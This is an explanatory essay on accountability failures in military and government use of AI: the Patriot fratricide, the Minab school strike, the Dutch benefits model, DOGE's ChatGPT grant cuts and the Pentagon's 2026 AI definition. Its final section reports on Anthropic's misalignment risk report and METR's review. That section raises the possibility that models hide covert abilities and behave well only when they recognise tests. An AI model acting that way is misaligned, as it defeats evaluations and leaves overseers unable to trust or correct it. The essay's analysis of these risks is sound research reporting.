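On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Nobody had hacked the battery. Its computer classified objects on radar by how they flew, and the descending Tornado matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

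The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many such missiles available around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. People wrote these rules by hand, but a trained model that nobody has tampered with can fail in the same way. The Patriot's software would have passed a hash check, and restoring it from a backup would have restored the fault.

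The missing safeguard was validation for that particular war. Testers could have run the flight paths of friendly aircraft through the classifier to see which ones looked like missiles. Even a very low error rate matters when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war. If a classifier mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms. If the enemy also fired one real missile of that type, friendly aircraft would have caused four of the five alarms.

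### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Minab School Strike*, in The Free Press Journal, summarises the fullest public account, a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former US officials.

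The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Walls separated it from the military area by about 2017, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but the note went into a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

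Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

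Every integrity control on the database could have worked without catching the problem, because those controls detect improper changes and here nobody had made a necessary update. A hash of the school's entry from 2016 would still have matched in 2026.

Before the Minab school strike, no rule made a target's entry expire unless somebody had recently checked it against new images, and nobody had the job of looking for civilians. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped condense hours of staff work on target lists into minutes, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's work on reducing civilian harm had gone. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

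US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needed 30 minutes per target to compare old and new images, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. A large command could probably find that many people, but officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets.

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources attribute the error to people, which weakens the case for blaming AI. An outdated database could have misled planners even without AI, and reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared newer images with older ones. But if the officials' account is right, Maven made it easier to skip that comparison, because staff thought the software was already doing it. A person who approves a target after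 seeing only what the software displays isn't an independent check on the software.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some. This should help, but it could also give staff another reason to assume the software has checked the intelligence.

### A Dutch model that treated nationality as a risk

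From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without learning why they had scored highly. The administration often stopped payments during an investigation, and under the strict rules of the time it could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

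The model was only one part of a wider campaign against fraud that harmed tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

None of this required a breach. Good access control would have kept outsiders from seeing the applicants' nationality, but it would not have led anyone to ask whether the model should use that information.

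A self-learning model can also make unequal treatment look justified. Suppose 2 per cent of applications contain mistakes, whatever the parents' nationality, but officials check 15 per cent of foreign parents' applications and 5 per cent of Dutch parents'. Out of 10,000 applications from each group, they will find 30 mistakes by foreign parents and ten by Dutch parents. If developers train a model on those results and count unchecked applications as correct, it will rate foreign parents as three times as likely to make mistakes. It will then send more of their applications for checks, and the next year's data will seem to confirm the pattern.

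The administration should have tested the model for discrimination before using it and regularly afterwards. Testers could have compared the scores of different groups and then checked a random sample from each, which would not depend on whom officials already suspected. The administration should also have told parents why it picked them, so that they could challenge the decision.

### Officials who relied on ChatGPT

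Sometimes the people using an AI system break the law. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholars, writers and research groups. Its staff had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to end the more than $100 million in funding (Collins, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, 2026). She also found that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection (Bloomberg Government, *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, 2026).

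The government argued that ChatGPT, not officials, had decided which grants to cut. McMahon rejected this and called the chatbot "the Government's chosen instrument" (IBTimes UK, *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*). She found not "a scintilla of evidence" that the two staff members involved had meaningfully reviewed the chatbot's reasons (The Verge Today, *Doge chatgpt grants canceled*, 2026).

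The ruling was not based on a security failure. Access control can establish that a person is allowed to use a tool, but not that they are allowed to make the decision it supports. The missing safeguard was a review of each cancellation by someone with legal authority over the grants before the letters went out.

### The 2026 definition of responsible AI

The Department of Defense's 2020 principles address some of these failures by calling for human judgment, testing within defined uses, and steps to minimise unintended bias. Pete Hegseth defined responsible AI more narrowly in a speech at SpaceX in Texas on 12 January 2026. He said it now meant "objectively truthful" AI, "employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department, according to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He added that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, along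 with other "social justice infusions" that he thought constrained and confused the department's use of the technology.

Hegseth had signed the Department of War's new AI strategy three days earlier. It bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and sets a 90-day deadline for benchmarks of "model objectivity". The department's contracts for AI services must include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The strategy does not mention or withdraw the five principles, but it requires the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it.

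| 2020 principle | Closest part of the 2026 definition | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsible** | "Within the laws" | Judgment and care where the law leaves a choice |
| **Equitable** | None | Steps against unintended bias, unless the bias makes an answer untrue |
| **Traceable** | None | Documentation, audits and staff's understanding of the system |
| **Reliable** | "Objectively truthful" and "employed securely" | Well-defined uses, and testing within them |
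| **Governable** | None | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves |

Other rules cover some of the omissions. For example, the White House requires national security AI to be steerable and controllable, and the weapons directive requires testing.

"Objectively truthful" is a reasonable standard for a system that reports what is in a photograph. It also covers some bias, since a face recognition system that misidentifies women more often than men gives more false answers about women. The standard works less well for a system that helps decide whom to investigate, because a risk score can be statistically accurate and still be an unfair reason to stop a family's benefits. It also would not have protected the school in Minab, because a system that repeated the site's incorrect database entry word for word would still have reported its data truthfully.

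### The case for relying on the law

Supporters of the narrower definition can point out that American forces already answer to the Constitution, statutes, the law of war and their superiors. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can face a court martial, even if a program suggested the target. An extra principle either repeats the law or adds a restriction that officials chose without a legislature's vote.

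Vague principles also slow work down, because staff have to argue about what they mean. In NSPM-11, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the White House complained that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption".

Even a critical account partly supports this argument. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) warns that commanders may interpret "meaningful human control" of weapons differently, or ignore it, because the strategy neither requires nor rescinds it. (The wording in the department's directive on autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment".) Such confusion is a reason for clearer rules, but these could be fewer or more detailed.

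The cases also help the supporters. McMahon ruled against DOGE without needing a code of AI ethics. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied existing law to Minab, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

### The critics' case

Critics reply that a definition built on security and law favours the things an auditor can check. An assessor can quickly confirm that every user logs in with two factors, but no similar test can show whether an agency should build a system, whether the system treats people fairly or how many civilians it puts at risk. A team short of time will do the work that has a form, a deadline and an official who can stop the project, which is usually the security work. This is consistent with GAO's finding that several defence AI projects had requirements that did not match the department's responsible AI tenets.

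NSPM-11 requires agency heads to report to the White House any exceptions to its supplier rules. But Small Wars Journal points out that it has no dedicated oversight or reporting requirement for its limits on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, so enforcing those limits depends entirely on commanders and agency heads.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum tells agencies to respect rights but, unlike the Biden-era framework, gives them little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also criticises a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States.

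These criticisms are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that security work caused it. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams shrank because the department cut them, not because security audits took up their time. DOGE's staff did not skip their review of the grants to make time for security paperwork. The crowding-out argument is more convincing for an ordinary program office, which has a fixed staff and a deadline for its authorization file.

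Congress has kept a broader view than Hegseth. The 2026 defence act requires an assessment framework that covers "compliance with ethical principles", orders intelligence agencies to track the fairness, transparency and lawfulness of their AI, and expands congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, sees cybersecurity as one area where Congress and the Pentagon agree, and thinks the department may apply the framework less cautiously than the text suggests.

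### Is the law enough, and who checks?

Both sides accept that military AI must comply with the law, but they disagree about whether existing law gives enough direction and about who finds out when somebody breaks it.

The law is better at setting limits than at prescribing methods. The law of war requires feasible precautions, but it does not require the image used to identify a target to be less than a year old. Somebody has to choose a maximum age, and responsible AI rules are one place to set it. Supporters of the 2026 definition could accept such a rule as a way of obeying the law. The harder disagreement is over conduct the law may not yet address, such as the AI-assisted surveillance that worried Anthropic.

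Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads mostly check themselves. In these cases, most of the effective pressure came from outside, and it came late. A regulator, parliament and the press took up the Dutch parents' cause, but only after the model had been running for years. The grant recipients could sue, and they won about 13 months after the cancellations.

The families in Minab have had much less. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers planned in October to hold back the Pentagon's own report until after the midterms at the earliest. Officials had described the inquiry as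 all but complete for several months, but a Pentagon official said it was still going on.

The House version of the next defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of finishing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. But the House deadline would not start while the department maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

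### When the system itself is the source

AI agents can themselves be the source of a security incident, a problem that neither the law nor the chain of command has had to deal with before. Most security rules treat the system as the target of an attack, but NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents that the system itself causes.

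Suppliers can't yet prove much about how their own models will behave. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and found the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

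Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's argument without testing the models, which is less than a security assessor normally does with a server. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that relied on the public report would have had too favourable a view of that monitoring.

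Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. The second possibility undermines calculations based on clean trials, which assume that the trials resemble real use. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test could pass every trial and still misbehave in an operation.

METR's conclusion also won't hold for long. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason weakens with each more capable version, and Hegseth wants the department to have new versions within 30 days of release.
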